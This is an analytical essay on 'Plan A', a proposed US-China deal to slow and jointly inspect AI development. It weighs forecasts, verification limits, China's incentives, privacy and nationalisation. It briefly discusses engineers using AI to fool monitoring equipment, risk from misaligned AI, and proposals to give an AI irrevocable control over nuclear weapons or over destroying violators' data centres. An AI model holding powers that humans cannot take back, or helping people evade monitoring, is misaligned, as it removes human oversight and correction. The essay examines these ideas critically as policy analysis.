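The plan puts the chance that governments adopt it, or something like it, at 5% to 20%. Even if they do, Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, and compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He told Axios that it is still worth recommending what would be good, although the audience probably won't listen.

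*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a 95% chance of a great future if governments carry out the plan well for ten years, 50% if they only cap computing power, with no exceptions for safety research, and 20% if there is no slowdown. The 95% doesn't contradict Kokotajlo's 15%, since governments could adopt the plan and then carry it out badly or abandon it. On these numbers, the quality of regulation matters more than whether there is a slowdown at all, so a plan that trusts no leader would still need very competent regulators.

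The deal may also come too late. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, but in the story the two governments don't reach a deal until 2029. In an August interview with Lawfare, he said he might regret having so little happen before then. He now thinks the United States should pass serious regulation first and then invite China to match it. That plan would fit his forecast better, and slower American progress would probably slow China too, since Chinese companies learn a lot from American ones.

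### The trust that remains

Verification can replace some of the trust that other plans place in a leader. If Chinese inspectors could enter an American data centre, China would not need to believe American promises about it. But inspectors can check only what they can find. The co-author estimates a risk of around 20% that a secret project overtakes the official ones or is on course to do so. Spies and engineers would also spend years looking for ways to fool the monitoring equipment, perhaps with the help of expert-level AI.

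Even with inspectors, governments have to agree on what counts as a violation, and the plan includes no procedure for settling disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that in the dispute over AI that learns on the job, the two presidents threaten each other until one gives way. Other countries' views count in proportion to their bargaining power. A government might reasonably refuse to put much of its economy within a rival's reach on those terms. One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to propose, that they would welcome a better idea, and that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present. It probably would, but that doesn't explain why either country would sign.

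Kokotajlo expects cooperation to involve hundreds of officials in constant contact, more like the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War than a treaty. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, he says the Americans never fully trusted the Soviets, who were spying on the Manhattan Project. The alliance shows that rivals can work together closely, but these two had already been attacked by a common enemy, and AI might not look like a threat until it is too late. The alliance also ended soon after the war, whereas Plan A needs its partners to keep cooperating for a decade while AI makes both of them richer and stronger.

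China's reasons for joining are uncertain too. Alexander thinks it would welcome an enforced tie because it is losing the race. The LessWrong critique questions whether China sees itself that way, since it leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else, and its AI models are only about eight months behind. Forethought warns that Plan A would help China catch up with the United States in both chips and algorithms, so China would be much more likely to win if the deal later collapsed. Forethought considers this a real drawback, because a Chinese victory would probably leave one dictator in charge of the world, but it expects the reduced danger from misaligned AI to outweigh it.

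The plan's largest assumption is that the American government will act wisely. Alexander writes that the other countries in the story pursue their own interests, while America is wise "by narrative fiat". This is a legitimate way to show what a good policy would lead to, but Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on a sensible American government, and he at least defends his confidence with two centuries of history. Plan A depends less on a president's character once the deal is in place, because foreign inspectors and open research would make many abuses visible, but more before then, because a president would have to give up a lead voluntarily.

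The deal would protect ordinary citizens less than it would protect the two governments. Almost everything people did with AI would pass through data centres that officials could monitor. The plan promises that some of these centres would keep no records, but the LessWrong critique notes that fully private use would get only about a millionth of the computing power available for use without that guarantee. A commenter on the critique argued that whoever carries out a plan to spread power will prefer a similar plan that keeps more power for themselves. This argument is too pessimistic about the parts of the deal that protect Washington and Beijing from each other, because each government would insist on them, but it is much more convincing about privacy, which both governments might be happy to drop. The plan's author replied that Plan A could allow more private use, and that surveillance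 would be worse in a race.

### If the government takes the companies instead

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the story never considers the obvious option of having the American government take over the AI companies. By 2028 in the story, voters are alarmed about AI and presidential candidates are competing to offer dramatic solutions. The reader argued that taking over unpopular companies would be easier to explain than a deal with China. The reader also saw a contradiction in the plan, because a government would make the deal only if it believed superintelligence was dangerous enough to justify it, and a government that believed this would not leave the technology in private hands.

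The argument is strong as a prediction about politics, although the government has so far preferred to control AI companies through contracts and orders. It is weaker as an objection to the deal itself, because China could inspect government laboratories as easily as private ones, and both countries could still limit their speed and publish their research. The damage would be inside the United States, where one owner would replace several competing companies. The main checks on a president who controlled all of the country's advanced AI would then be foreign inspectors and whatever the public could find in the training records. To keep the plan's protection against a dictator at home, the deal would have to require several independent developers in each country. Neither government would have an obvious reason to ask for that.

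### Handing some powers to AI

By around 2040 in the story, researchers are confident that they have fully aligned AI. According to Alexander, governments then give it the final say over what he calls the "sovereignty layer" of the state. Presidents and party leaders would still make everyday policy, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for anyone attempting a coup. He argues that the remaining dangers, such as war or the collapse of the deal, would by then come from badly behaved humans, so the AI should hold those powers instead.

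Forethought proposes something similar at an earlier stage. Since governments might hesitate to destroy a cheat's data centres, highly reliable AI could do it automatically once it detected a violation. This would make the threat much more believable, but it would also let a false alarm destroy a large part of the economy before any human could intervene.

The plan avoids relying on trust in any company or government, but it ends by entrusting an AI with powers that no human could take back. That may be reasonable if the alignment research has gone as well as hoped. The AI would not have overseen anyone's election campaign and would have no family or party to reward. But it would have to decide what counts as a coup, which can be hard to tell. Somebody would also have to certify that the AI was ready. In the story, this happens after ten years of open research and mutual inspection, when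 many countries have been able to study the same evidence. If the deal had given way to secrecy by then, whoever still controlled the data centres would decide whether the AI was ready.
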